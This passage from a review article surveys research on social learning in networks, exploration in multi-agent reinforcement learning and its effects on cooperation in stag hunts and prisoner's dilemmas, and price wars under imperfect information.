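One possible explanation is that the two studies used problems of different difficulty. In the laboratory experiments in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, people guessed numbers and saw their neighbours' guesses and scores. Networks made up of local cliques did better on problems that needed broad exploration, while networks with more long-distance links did better on problems that needed less.

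Difficulty matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) produced both results on the same problem by changing how agents copied. They simulated 100 agents in ten networks. In each period, an agent looked at three of its contacts and considered either the solution with the highest payoff (the "best member" rule) or the most common one (conformity). Under both rules, it switched only if that solution was better than its own, and otherwise tried changing one digit of its own solution.

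On rugged problems, agents that followed the best member did better in inefficient networks, while conformists did better in efficient ones. Agents that follow the best member soon settle on one local peak, so it helps if information reaches them slowly. Conformists converge more slowly and search for longer, so they benefit from a network that spreads good solutions. Conformity also gave higher final payoffs than the best-member rule in every network. Barkoczi and Galesic found the same reversal on the landscape that Mason and Watts used.

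Lazer and Friedman's agents followed the best member, while Mason and Watts's participants seem to have behaved more like conformists, since they were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their contacts had. The copying rule is therefore a good candidate for explaining why the two studies conflict, although Barkoczi and Galesic acknowledge that they don't know exactly what rules the participants followed.

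In experiments, people do not always solve problems better in efficient networks. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* reports 16 competitions in which data scientists worked on difficult statistical modelling problems and adopted only solutions that were better than their own. In every competition, groups with inefficient networks did better, both on average and in the best solution any member found.

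The kind of information people share may matter as much as whom they copy. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) simulates groups of 16 agents with different skills. Each agent can see some promising solutions that the others miss. An agent that copies adopts the solution of its most successful contact. An agent that collaborates keeps its current solution and learns which similar solutions its contacts can see, like someone asking a colleague for ideas.

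Groups arranged in a line did better than fully connected groups when agents only copied, but worse when agents only collaborated. On rugged problems, the best solution found by groups that mostly copied was worse than the best found by agents working alone, although the groups' average solution was better. Pure collaboration produced the best individual discoveries but left the weakest members behind. The better strategy depends on whether the group needs one excellent solution or a good one for every member.

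*Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) found a similar split in an experiment with 16-person networks. When people's contacts were closely connected to one another, the group gathered more varied information but proposed less varied theories about what it meant.

A group can also vary when its members communicate. In experiments on problem-solving, people who could always see one another's answers had better answers on average than people working alone, but their best answers were worse. People who could look only from time to time also had the higher average, and their best answers were no worse than those of people working alone. The simulations of Akçakır and colleagues also support changing how members interact over time, since fully connected groups that collaborated first and copied later combined the main advantages of both.

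### Partly separated groups

Organisations can also slow the spread of ideas by dividing people into teams. *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design* (Fang, Lee and Schilling, 2010) changes March's model so that members learn directly from better-performing contacts instead of from a code. In this version, a moderate number of links between teams gives the best final performance.

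*Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks* (Fang, Lee and Schilling, 2006), an earlier version of the study, describes the simulations in detail. Each of 280 members has beliefs on 100 questions and is at first linked to six others in the same team. The program then replaces a proportion β of the links with random ones between teams. To make the problem rugged, it can group the questions into bundles that score nothing unless every answer is right. With bundles of five, for example, a member with four right answers in a bundle scores no better on it than a member with none.

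Final performance was highest when about 10 percent of links ran between teams. With almost no such links, good ideas stayed in the teams where they arose, and learning was slow and poor. When all the links were random, the organisation learned fastest but lost its variety of ideas early and ended with lower performance. The 2010 study reports that the advantage of moderate linking holds across a wide range of problem difficulty, environmental change and staff turnover.

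### When copying is cheap

Even when a problem has one obvious right answer, sharing may not help a group on average if copying replaces direct experience. Rogers (1988) showed this in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* with a model of a changing environment. Individual learners always find the behaviour that suits current conditions, but learning it lowers their fitness. Social learners avoid this loss by copying somebody from the previous generation, but the behaviour they copy may be out of date.

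Let p be the share of social learners and u the probability that conditions change between generations, making the old behaviour useless. A social learner has the right behaviour only if conditions have stayed the same and the person it copied was right. That person was either an individual learner, who was certainly right, or another social learner, who was right with the same probability q. So q = (1 − u)[(1 − p) + pq], which gives

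q = (1 − u)(1 − p) / [1 − (1 − u)p]

*Does Culture Evolve?* uses an equivalent formula to plot how well each type does. Suppose the right behaviour earns 1, learning individually reduces this by 0.5, and u is 0.2. The first social learner in a population of individual learners earns 0.8 on average, while the others earn 0.5, so copying spreads. As it spreads, fewer people check current conditions, and the copied behaviour becomes less reliable. When three quarters of the population are copying, q has fallen to 0.5 and both types earn 0.5 on average, the same as everyone earned before anyone copied.

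*Model 18*, a tutorial on simulating social learning, explains that this result is known as Rogers' paradox because it contradicts the common claim that learning from others makes a population better off. The situation resembles the producer-scrounger game, except that copiers lower the average quality of what there is to copy rather than taking anything from the people they copy.

The paradox depends on people copying without checking. In later models, learners who test what they copy and work things out for themselves if it fails can raise the population's average success. This is consistent with an experiment in which groups of people tracked moving resources in a three-dimensional game. *Payoff selectivity drives collective intelligence during dynamic resource tracking in humans* reports that being in a group did not automatically help people, and that how selectively they responded to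 others' success mattered most.

### The social learning tournament

To compare a wider range of strategies, researchers offered a €10,000 prize for the program that learned best in a changing environment. *Why Copy Others?* (2010) presents the results. *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2011) explains the design and examines the effects on populations.

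Each simulation had 100 agents and 100 possible actions, whose payoffs changed from time to time. In each round an agent could innovate, observe or exploit. Innovating revealed the exact payoff of an action the agent did not know. Observing showed another agent's action and its payoff, with some risk of error about both. Exploiting meant performing a known action and collecting the payoff. Innovating and observing each used up a round, so copying took as much time as independent learning. Agents lived for 50 rounds on average, and those with higher average payoffs were more likely to pass on their strategy.

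The most successful strategies learned almost entirely by copying, although most theory had predicted that a mixture of copying and independent learning would win. The agents they copied were usually performing the best action they knew, so copying even a randomly chosen agent was likely to work better than trying a random action. Successful strategies copied mainly when their payoffs had fallen, and spent most of their time exploiting what they had already learned. The winning program, discountmachine, also gave less weight to old information.

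But strategies that did well against their competitors did not always raise the population's average payoff. The simulations normally allowed copying errors, which helped the population explore by sometimes introducing actions that nobody had been performing. When Rendell and colleagues removed these errors, populations that relied more on copying had lower average payoffs.

Copying also led a population to know more actions but perform fewer of them. In March's model of an organisation, a member who accepts the code's answer loses its old belief, but agents in the tournament remembered the actions they had stopped using and could return to them when payoffs changed. A group can therefore behave very uniformly and still keep the variety it needs to adapt, if its members remember the alternatives.

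### What this implies for rivals

In nearly all of these models, a solution is worth the same to one agent however many others use it, which is not the case among rivals. In March's second model, organisations compete to be first, and each one's result varies randomly around its average. Against a single rival, an organisation can improve its chances only by raising its average. As the number of rivals grows, having more variable results helps more. March suggests that close coordination and exchange of information tend to raise average performance but make an outstanding result less likely. Competitors in such a race may therefore have a reason to keep exploring separately.

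None of these models includes customers or other outsiders whom the group could exploit, so the models alone cannot show that sharing information leads to collusion. They suggest that sharing can help rivals settle on the same behaviour sooner, but that behaviour could just as well be charging a low price as a high one.

Suppose the two sellers of an identical product from the first section can see each other's profits, and each copies whichever price earned more. Whenever one undercuts the other, the lower price earns more and both adopt it, so the price falls until it is close to cost. If they instead compared what each price earns when both charge it, they would choose 2, the most customers will pay, because each would earn 0.50 at that price but only 0.45 at 1.90.

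## Does more exploration make learning agents more cooperative or less?

More exploration can make learning agents either more or less cooperative. In some games, a period of random trials moves them from a bad outcome to a good one, while in others it does the reverse. The payoffs explain part of the difference, and theorists have worked that part out exactly for simple games. The rest depends on the learners, including what they remember and whether they ever stop exploring.

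### Quantal response equilibrium

Much of the theory concerns smooth Q-learning, an idealised form of Q-learning with softmax exploration. The agents have no memory of past rounds. Each agent's estimate for an action moves steadily toward the average payoff that the action would earn against the other agents' current behaviour. Kianercy and Galstyan (2012), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, write this as

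dQ(a)/dt = α[r(a) − Q(a)]

where r(a) is the average payoff of action a and α is the learning rate. (The equation assumes that an agent updates all its estimates at the same speed, even for actions it rarely takes, which ordinary Q-learning does not do.)

Once the estimates match the average payoffs, each agent takes action a with probability proportional to exp(r(a)/T), where T is the temperature. But those payoffs depend on how often the other agents take each of their actions, and the others respond to the first agent in the same way. When all these probabilities are consistent with one another, the agents are in a quantal response equilibrium. Each agent then takes better actions more often than worse ones, but does not always take the best one. These equilibria are close to Nash equilibria when the temperature is near zero, and at very high temperatures every agent chooses almost evenly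 among its actions.

Suppose two agents with the same payoffs each choose between two actions, and both take the first with probability x. Let D(x) be how much more the first action then earns, on average, than the second. The equilibrium condition is

ln[x/(1 − x)] = D(x)/T

In a pure coordination game, each agent earns 1 if they choose the same action and 0 if they don't. The first action earns x on average and the second earns 1 − x, so D(x) = 2x − 1. The equation always has a solution at x = 1/2. At that point, the left side has slope 4 and the right side has slope 2/T. If T is below 1/2, the right side is steeper, and the two sides meet again once above x = 1/2 and once below it, which gives three fixed points. If T is 1/2 or more, the only fixed point is x = 1/2.

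At a temperature of 0.25, agents that have settled on the first action take it 98 percent of the time. That share falls to 86 percent at 0.4 and 62 percent at 0.49, and at 0.5 and above they choose each action half the time. Mathematicians call this kind of change in the number of fixed points a bifurcation. If the temperature later drops back below 0.5, the agents will settle on one of the two actions, though possibly not the one they started with. Switching doesn't lower their reward, which is 1 for either action.

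### Exploration in a stag hunt

In a stag hunt, two hunters earn 4 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts stag alone earns 0, and one who hunts hare earns 3 whatever the other does. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria, but both hunters prefer the one where they hunt stag.

If the other agent hunts stag with probability x, stag earns 4x and hare earns 3. The equilibrium condition is therefore

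ln[x/(1 − x)] = (4x − 3)/T

Suppose two agents start out hunting stag together. The temperature rises from 0.1 to 10 and then falls back, slowly enough that the agents always have time to settle. The table shows how often each agent hunts stag.

| Temperature | While it rises | While it falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 99% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 97% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.3 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
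| 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 10 | 47% | 47% |

The change comes at a temperature of about 0.28. The agents still hunt stag about 92 percent of the time just below it, but just above it that fixed point no longer exists, and at the only one left both agents almost always hunt hare. They keep hunting hare even if the temperature is lowered again, because an agent whose partner hunts hare has no reason to hunt stag, and they end up earning 3 each instead of 4.

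This is because an agent that explores a great deal chooses almost at random. Against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action, stag earns 2 on average and hare earns 3. Joint hare is therefore the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in a symmetric game like this one means that its action does better against such a partner. Kianercy and Galstyan find that in most coordination games with two players and two actions, only the risk-dominant equilibrium remains when the temperature passes the critical level.

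The same exploration would help if the payoff for hare were 1 instead of 3. Stag would then be the better choice against a partner that chooses by coin toss, so two agents stuck on hare would move to stag after a period of heavy exploration, and each would earn 4 instead of 1.

### How large the gains and losses can be

Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, prove that exploration can raise or lower agents' earnings by an arbitrarily large factor. For any number M, there is a game in which agents that explore for a while and then stop end up with at most 1/M of what they would otherwise have earned, and another in which they end up with at least M times as much. Both results hold for a range of starting points, even if only one agent explores.

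Exploration can cause a large loss in a version of the stag hunt where hunting stag together pays each agent 100, hunting stag alone pays −100 and hunting hare pays 1. Against a partner that chooses at random, stag earns 0 on average and hare earns 1, so exploration leads the agents to hare and each earns 1 instead of 100. Exploration can also produce a large gain in a coordination game where matching on one action pays 1 and matching on the other pays 100. Agents that start on the first action will move to the second if they explore enough.

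A second theorem explains why the agents cannot return. In the original stag hunt, stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts it more than 3/4 of the time. If both agents hunted stag with a probability between 1/2 and 3/4, they would be choosing the worse action more often than the better one, which cannot happen in a quantal response equilibrium at any temperature. Heavy exploration brings the agents to a point just below 1/2, and they cannot cross this range as the temperature falls.

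One explorer is enough to move both agents to hare because its partner responds to it. Once the explorer hunts stag less than three quarters of the time, a partner that explores very little will switch to hare. The explorer then does better by hunting hare too, and will keep hunting it after it stops exploring.

When agents prefer different equilibria, the result is harder to predict. Leonardos and Piliouras simulate the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both agents want to choose the same action but disagree about which one. The set of equilibria in this game has no such gap, and the outcome depends on how much each agent explores and when. With the first agent's exploration schedule unchanged, two different schedules for the second agent led to different outcomes.

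Exploration can also help agents find a good outcome among many. Leonardos and Piliouras simulated a game with ten actions per agent from 100 starting points. Before exploring, the agents settled on various outcomes, many of them poor. After the exploration rate rose and fell once, every run ended at the best outcome. Their theory does not guarantee this, since the stag hunters also all end up at the same outcome, but not the best one.

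### Prisoner's dilemmas without memory

For agents without memory, a prisoner's dilemma has no cooperative equilibrium that exploration could destroy or restore. Kianercy and Galstyan show that smooth Q-learning then has only one resting point at each temperature. In the money game from the first section, defecting always pays 0.20 more than cooperating, so the probability of cooperating is

x = 1/[1 + exp(0.2/T)]

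The agents cooperate 2 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.05, 12 percent at 0.1 and 45 percent at 1. Their average payoff rises from 2.03 to 2.72 over the same range. More exploration therefore makes them more cooperative, but only because their choices become closer to random, so it can't raise cooperation above 50 percent.

Simulated agents can behave quite differently from what this formula predicts. *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas* (Mintz and Fu, 2024) studies five Q-learners that can each contribute 1 to a public good. In one version, every contribution returns 0.90 to each member of the group, so contributing always leaves an agent 0.10 worse off. At a temperature of 0.5, the formula predicts that agents contribute 45 percent of the time, but the simulated agents contributed 85 percent of the time when they learned fast and gave little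 weight to the future.

Mintz and Fu point out that an agent's payoff depends mostly on what the others do. If an agent contributes when the others do too, it receives a high payoff and raises its estimate for contributing, even though it would have earned slightly more by holding back. It may not learn this because, unlike the agents in the formula, it updates its estimate only for the action it took.

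In another set of simulations, Mintz and Fu varied the temperature. As it increased, contributions first rose and then fell back toward 50 percent.

### Remembering the last round

Agents that remember the last round can make their cooperation depend on it. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) studies two ε-greedy learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one version, each agent gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator loses 0.2.

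The last round can have gone in four ways, and an agent needs an action for each. As *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) sets out for the same kind of game, this gives 16 strategies for each agent and 256 possible pairs. When exploration is rare, only three pairs are stable, and in each of them both agents use the same strategy:

| Strategy | After both cooperated | After only one cooperated | After both defected |
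|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |

Two agents using grim trigger can cooperate, but a single exploratory defection ends it. If ε is 0.01, each agent defects by accident once in 200 rounds, so cooperation lasts about 100 rounds on average. It resumes only when both cooperate by accident in the same round, which happens about once in 40,000 rounds. If the agents use win-stay, lose-shift instead, an accidental defection leads to one round of mutual defection, after which both cooperate again.

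This second kind of cooperation can survive some exploration, but not too much. With the payoffs above, Barfuss and Meylahn's condition for win-stay, lose-shift to be stable is

δ > (1 − 0.3ε) / [2(1 − ε)²]

where δ is the discount factor. If ε is close to zero, δ must exceed 0.5, because defecting gains 0.5 now and costs 1 in the next round. The requirement rises to 0.60 when ε is 0.1 and 0.93 when ε is 0.3. Above about 0.33, even the most patient agents cannot sustain this strategy, because too much of what happens in the next round is random.

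Agents also have to find the win-stay, lose-shift strategy. Barfuss and Meylahn first removed the randomness from learning by basing each update on the average experience the current strategies would produce. From 250 random starting points, at most 40 to 50 percent of pairs learned win-stay, lose-shift, and only when the learning rate and ε were not too large. Values below 0.1 were small enough in every case they studied.

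Barfuss and Meylahn then had agents learn from actual samples of play, updating after every 2,048 or 4,096 rounds. With ε at 0.1, the share of pairs that reached win-stay, lose-shift rose above 80 percent. They suggest that random variation between samples pushes agents out of the other two strategies more easily than out of win-stay, lose-shift.

The game involves no chance, so after the random start, exploratory moves are the only source of this variation. Here, a little exploration therefore helps agents leave bad strategies, but a lot makes the good strategy unprofitable.

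### Choosing partners

Memory can also help agents choose whom to play with. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a population of Q-learners to play a prisoner's dilemma. At the start of each round, each agent saw every other agent's last action and chose a partner. When partners were assigned at random instead, the agents quickly learned to defect and kept defecting.

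When agents could choose their partners, almost all of them defected at first. After about 2,500 episodes, they had become better at picking partners who had cooperated, and they mostly exploited those partners. After about 5,000, agents began to defect against partners who had just defected, which made exploitation less rewarding. By about 15,000 episodes, most encounters ended in mutual cooperation, and the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last action.

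In these runs, ε was 0.05 when agents played and 0.1 when they chose partners. With more exploration, the population moved through the phases faster but cooperated less at the end. With too little, it did not reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes. Anastassacos and colleagues explain that exploration helps a cooperator when everyone else is defecting, because some of the others' random moves are cooperative, but harms cooperators when everyone is cooperating, because some random moves are defections.

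The same exploration rate can lead to very different levels of cooperation depending on which agents play each other. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) kept the exploration rate ε at 0.05 and placed 32 learning agents on 300 different networks, where each agent played only with its neighbours. Agents defected more in networks with more links or shorter paths between agents. In one family of random networks, mutual defection exceeded 80 percent in all but one case when the average path was shorter than 2.5 steps.

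Son and colleagues argue that an agent with many neighbours rarely meets the same strategy several times in a row, so it has less to gain from cooperating with partners who retaliate. Short paths between agents also let defection spread faster. So the well-connected networks that help some groups find good solutions can make cooperation harder to sustain.

More information about partners did not always increase cooperation either. In another test, agents chose their partners and could recall only each partner's last action. When Son and colleagues also told the agents who each partner was, mutual cooperation fell below 30 percent. Their explanation is that a defector had to learn to exploit only the one agent it picked, while a popular cooperator had to learn to retaliate against many. When agents could see a partner's last five or ten actions, mutual cooperation rose above 50 percent.

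### When defection damages the environment

Exploration can help agents cooperate even without memory if defection has lasting consequences. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies two agents in an environment that can be prosperous or degraded. In the prosperous state they play a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 4 and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator loses 1. Any defection degrades the environment, and both agents then get nothing until it recovers, which takes 20 periods on average.

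The agents use a learning method that adds a bonus for varied behaviour, and the size of the bonus plays the same role as the temperature in softmax. With a discount factor of 0.9, Geng and colleagues' equations have the following stable outcomes:

| Exploration strength | How often agents cooperate in the prosperous state |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% or almost always, depending on where they start |
| 1.5 | Almost always |
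| 3 | 52% or almost always, depending on where they start |
| 5.5 | 51% |

With little exploration, agents that defect too often at the start keep defecting. A moderate amount leads all of them to cooperate, however they start out. With much more, habits of cooperation become as hard to maintain as habits of defection, and eventually the agents choose almost at random.

The stag hunt helps explain this. An agent gives up 1 in payoff by cooperating, and this keeps the environment prosperous only if the other agent cooperates too. With these numbers, cooperating is worthwhile only if the other agent's probability of cooperating is above 48 percent. Exploration pulls defectors' probability of cooperating toward 50 percent, which is just enough to make cooperation the better choice.

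The same exploration would do harm if the agents were less patient. With a discount factor of 0.5, the break-even probability would be 64 percent. Heavy exploration would bring cooperating agents below that level, and they would continue to defect after exploration stopped. So this result does not show that exploration generally helps when the environment responds to what agents do.

### One policy for 900 agents

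The agents in all these studies learn separately, but designers of large systems often train one neural network to control every agent, because it can learn from all their experience at once. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) tested such a system with 900 agents on a grid, each playing a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. The network chose each agent's action based on the most recent actions of that agent and its neighbours.

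The agents used softmax exploration, with a temperature that fell steadily over 95,000 training steps. Weng and Lee then turned learning off and measured cooperation for 5,000 steps at a temperature of 0.1. They ran each setting 30 times. Training at higher temperatures led to less cooperation, especially when the payoffs strongly favoured defection. The temperature during measurement was always the same, so random moves at that stage cannot account for the difference.

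The training schedule may explain part of this. Training began with a lot of exploration and the temperature reached its lowest level only at the end, so the network had little time to learn how agents behave when they explore less. Weng and Lee also found that the gap between the network's estimates for cooperating and defecting shrank almost to zero as exploration increased.

They suspected that the network was failing because it had no input showing how much exploration was going on. The same pattern of neighbours' actions could reflect what the network had learned or be mostly random. When they added both the current temperature and the stage of training to the network's inputs, cooperation rose slightly as exploration increased, instead of falling. Adding only one of the two helped at some levels of exploration but not at others.

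Weng and Lee also divided the agents at random into ten groups, each with its own network. With separate networks, cooperation partly recovered at high levels of exploration, which they take as evidence that sharing one network causes the problem. This evidence is weaker because the grouped agents cooperated much less to begin with. To compare the two systems, Weng and Lee had to define a collapse as cooperation below 55 percent for the single network and below 15 percent for the groups.

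### Who explores, and what they choose between

If random defections harm cooperation and random cooperation helps it, it should matter which agents explore. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, tested this with 40,000 Q-learners on a grid. Each agent has a reputation between 0 and 100, which rises when it cooperates and falls when it defects. Its exploration rate depends on how its reputation compares with that of its neighbours. In the strongest version of the rule,

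ε = ε₀^(1 + tanh d)

where ε₀ is the normal rate and d is the agent's reputation minus its neighbours' average, divided by 100. The function tanh keeps the adjustment between −1 and 1. If the normal rate is 2 percent, an agent 50 points below its neighbours explores 12 percent of the time, while one 50 points above them explores 0.3 percent of the time.

Cooperation was higher under this rule than when every agent explored at the normal rate. When Li and colleagues reversed the rule, so that agents with good reputations explored more, cooperation was lower. They found the same pattern when reputation affected only exploration, not rewards. Part of the effect arises because half of a defector's random moves are cooperative, but at these exploration rates that would add only a few percentage points to cooperation.

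Li and colleagues also varied the normal exploration rate. Cooperation rose slightly as exploration increased from a very low level, dropped sharply at intermediate rates, and then climbed back toward 50 percent as behaviour became completely random. Mintz and Fu found almost the opposite in their public-goods game, where intermediate temperatures were best for cooperation. Li and colleagues' agents depend on stable neighbourhoods of cooperators, and frequent random defections break these up. In either game, comparing only two exploration rates could show an increase or a decrease in cooperation, depending on the rates chosen.

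In some systems, the amount of exploration hardly affects cooperation. *Evolution of cooperation in enterprise resource-sharing networks with dynamic participation* (2026) simulates firms that explore different decision methods instead of choosing directly between cooperating and defecting. Cooperation stayed between about 80 and 84 percent at every exploration rate from 0 to 1. Firms cooperated this much even when they picked their decision method at random, so learning which method works best cannot be the main source of their cooperation.

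### Constant or fading exploration

In experiments where exploration never stops, part of any fall in cooperation comes from the random moves themselves rather than from what the agents have learned. Two agents that have both learned always to cooperate will do so together in only 90 percent of rounds if ε is 0.1, and in 72 percent if it is 0.3.

Anastassacos and colleagues' explanation suggests that agents should explore a lot while most of them defect and less once they cooperate. Exploration that starts high and fades seems to fit this pattern, but in Leonardos and Piliouras's stag hunt, it leads both agents to hunt hare from any starting point. A burst of exploration can change which equilibrium agents reach, and its effects can last after exploration stops.

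Reducing exploration over time can also keep cooperation from breaking down. Two agents using grim trigger stop cooperating after about 100 rounds if ε stays at 0.01. If exploration stops while both are cooperating, neither will defect by accident, and they can keep cooperating indefinitely.

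## When does exploration start or prolong conflict?

Two agents that use grim trigger stop cooperating after a single exploratory defection, because each responds to it as it would to a deliberate one. Exploration can also cause conflict when agents discover something worth fighting over. In zero-sum games, the agents are in conflict from the start, and exploration affects how the conflict develops.

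### When a trial looks like an attack

Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last action, is milder than grim trigger because it punishes each defection only once. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod began in 1978. But players in those tournaments never made a wrong move by accident, as Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak point out in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (2007).

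Suppose two tit-for-tat players each act at random with probability ε in every round. Half of these random actions match what tit-for-tat would have done, so each player deviates from it with probability ε/2. Researchers treat these deviations as errors, but deliberate exploration looks the same to the partner.

Let x be the share of rounds in which a player cooperates in the long run. It cooperates if its partner has just cooperated and it doesn't slip, or if its partner has just defected and it does slip. This gives

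x = (1 − ε/2)x + (ε/2)(1 − x)

For any ε above zero, the only solution is x = 1/2. After one slip, the players take turns defecting. The next slip is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to cooperation, and mutual defection lasts until somebody slips again. The players end up spending a quarter of their time cooperating, a quarter defecting, and half taking turns. A lower ε makes each phase last longer but doesn't change these proportions.

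Hauert and Stenull (2002), in *Simple Adaptive Strategy Wins the Prisoner's Dilemma*, note that these players earn only what they would by tossing coins. In the money game from the first section, that is 2.80 per round instead of 3.60. Letting exploration fade to zero doesn't reliably fix this either. If exploration stops after a long time, the players have only a one in four chance of being in the cooperative phase.

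More forgiving players can recover from a slip. A generous tit-for-tat player always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability q after its partner defects. A single slip then leads to (1 − q)/q retaliations on average, which is nine if q is 1/10 and two if q is 1/3.

Players using win-stay, lose-shift repeat their action if their partner cooperated and change it if their partner defected. They recover from a slip after only one round of mutual defection. The table shows what happens after player A slips in round 2, with A's action listed first. The last column shows another rule, explained below.

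| Round | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift | Tit-for-tat with amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| 2 (A slips) | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| 3 | C, D | D, D | D, D |
| 4 | D, C | C, C | C, D |
| 5 | C, D | C, C | C, C |

In the money game, a slip costs a pair playing win-stay, lose-shift 4.80 in total. It costs a pair playing generous tit-for-tat the same on average if q, the probability that a player forgives a defection, is 1/3. That average falls as q rises.

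Defectors can exploit forgiveness. A player who always defects earns 2 + 1.8q per round against generous tit-for-tat in the money game. That is more than the 3.60 from cooperating only if q is above 8/9, but the threshold would be lower in a game where defecting was more tempting. Defectors can also exploit win-stay, lose-shift players, who cooperate with a constant defector every second round.

Imhof and colleagues studied which strategy spreads in a large population where players with higher payoffs reproduce more and players sometimes make the wrong move by mistake. A player who cooperates loses c and gives its partner b. With four strategies (always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift), win-stay, lose-shift takes over if b is more than twice c, and otherwise always defect does. Tit-for-tat never takes over, but without it, win-stay, lose-shift would take over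 only if b were at least three times c.

When generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/10 was added, it did best at lower benefits. When b was twice c, the population used it 67 percent of the time and constant defection 30 percent. When b was three times c, win-stay, lose-shift again took over completely. Which kind of forgiveness works best therefore depends on how much players gain from cooperating.

The effect of exploration also depends on whether the players move at the same time. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) notes that win-stay, lose-shift does not correct errors when players take turns. Suppose both players use this strategy, cooperating only if their latest actions were the same, and A defects by accident. B then defects, A cooperates, B defects, A defects and B cooperates. The pattern continues, with two defections for every cooperative move, until a player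 makes another mistake.

*Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (Yi, Baek and Choi, 2016) looked for a rule that restores cooperation after a mistake without letting anyone exploit the player repeatedly. The rule also had to exploit partners who always cooperate, because such partners could otherwise spread and make room for defectors. No rule that uses only the last round meets all three conditions. Of the 65,536 rules that use the last two rounds, four do, and they differ only in how players respond when both make a mistake in the same round.

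Under the rule they chose, a player normally uses tit-for-tat. After its own slip, it does the opposite of its partner's last action until both cooperate again, or until the partner alone has defected twice in a row. In the table, A defects once more and then cooperates while B retaliates, after which both cooperate again. To follow this rule, a player needs to recognise only its own slips, which an ε-greedy agent could do because it knows when it has acted at random.

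### Evidence on noise and forgiveness

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber tested how people cope with accidental moves. Their 384 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money, and after each round the game continued with probability 7/8. In some sessions, the computer reversed each move with a known probability. Players learned when it had reversed their own move but not when it had reversed their partner's, which put them in much the same position as agents that explore.

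In the version with the largest gains from cooperating, people cooperated 78 percent of the time when the computer reversed no moves, 82 percent when it reversed one in sixteen, and 59 percent when it reversed one in eight. Reducing a high rate of random moves therefore seems to help, but eliminating a low rate may not. These games lasted only about eight rounds on average, so occasional reversals had little time to reduce cooperation.

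People were also more patient when they knew that a defection might be an accident. In the noisy games where cooperation could be an equilibrium, they cooperated 63 to 77 percent of the time right after their partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 percent in games without noise. Few people used tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift. The most common cooperative strategies waited for two or three defections before retaliating, and they earned more than uncooperative strategies. When the gains from cooperation were too small for any cooperative equilibrium, always defecting earned the most.

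There is less evidence on signalling. In the evolutionary model of *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, players can apologise after breaking an agreement. This raises cooperation if the apology is sincere, meaning that the player gives up enough payoff to make it. If players gave up very little, apologies would be of little use, because a player could defect on purpose and then apologise. The same problem would arise if agents could simply announce that a harmful action had been an experiment.

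### Price wars that nobody caused

In the games above, players can see what their partner did. In Green and Porter's 1984 model, *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, firms agree to hold back output to keep the price high, but each sees only its own output and the market price. A low price may mean that a rival has produced too much or that demand was weak.

When the price falls below a set level, the firms produce more for a fixed number of periods, then restrict output again. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so every price war follows bad luck. The firms know this but must still carry out the price war, because each would do better by cheating if low prices had no consequences.

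A numerical example shows how long the wars must be. Suppose each firm earns 4 more per period under restraint than in a price war, and could gain another 3 in one period by cheating. The price is too low in 10 percent of periods when nobody cheats and in 40 percent when one firm does. The discount factor is 0.95. If L is a firm's total loss from a war, cheating does not pay as long as

3 ≤ 0.95 × (0.4 − 0.1) × L

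A longer war raises L, and the shortest war that satisfies this condition lasts four periods. Wars break out after an average of ten periods of restraint, so the firms spend 29 percent of their time fighting.

Now suppose the firms experiment with their output, so that the price is too low in 20 percent of periods even when nobody cheats. A low price is now weaker evidence of cheating, so the punishment has to be more severe. The shortest price war that deters cheating lasts 31 periods, and the firms spend 86 percent of their time in price wars.

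Less exploration would help these firms, and so would better information about one another's output. But they could not simply forgive more, because wars shorter than four periods in the original example would make cheating profitable. Customers would see all this differently, since they pay less during a price war. (Q-learning sellers can also start a price war by trying a higher price.)

### Fighting over finds

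In the basic producer-scrounger game, animals share a find without fighting. *Fighting for resources* (Dubois and Giraldeau, 2005) analyses a game in which animals may fight over food. Earlier work often used the hawk-dove game, where two animals contest food worth V. Doves give way to hawks, and when two hawks fight, the loser is injured and loses C. If C is greater than V, the stable proportion of hawks is V/C, so more valuable food leads to more fighting.

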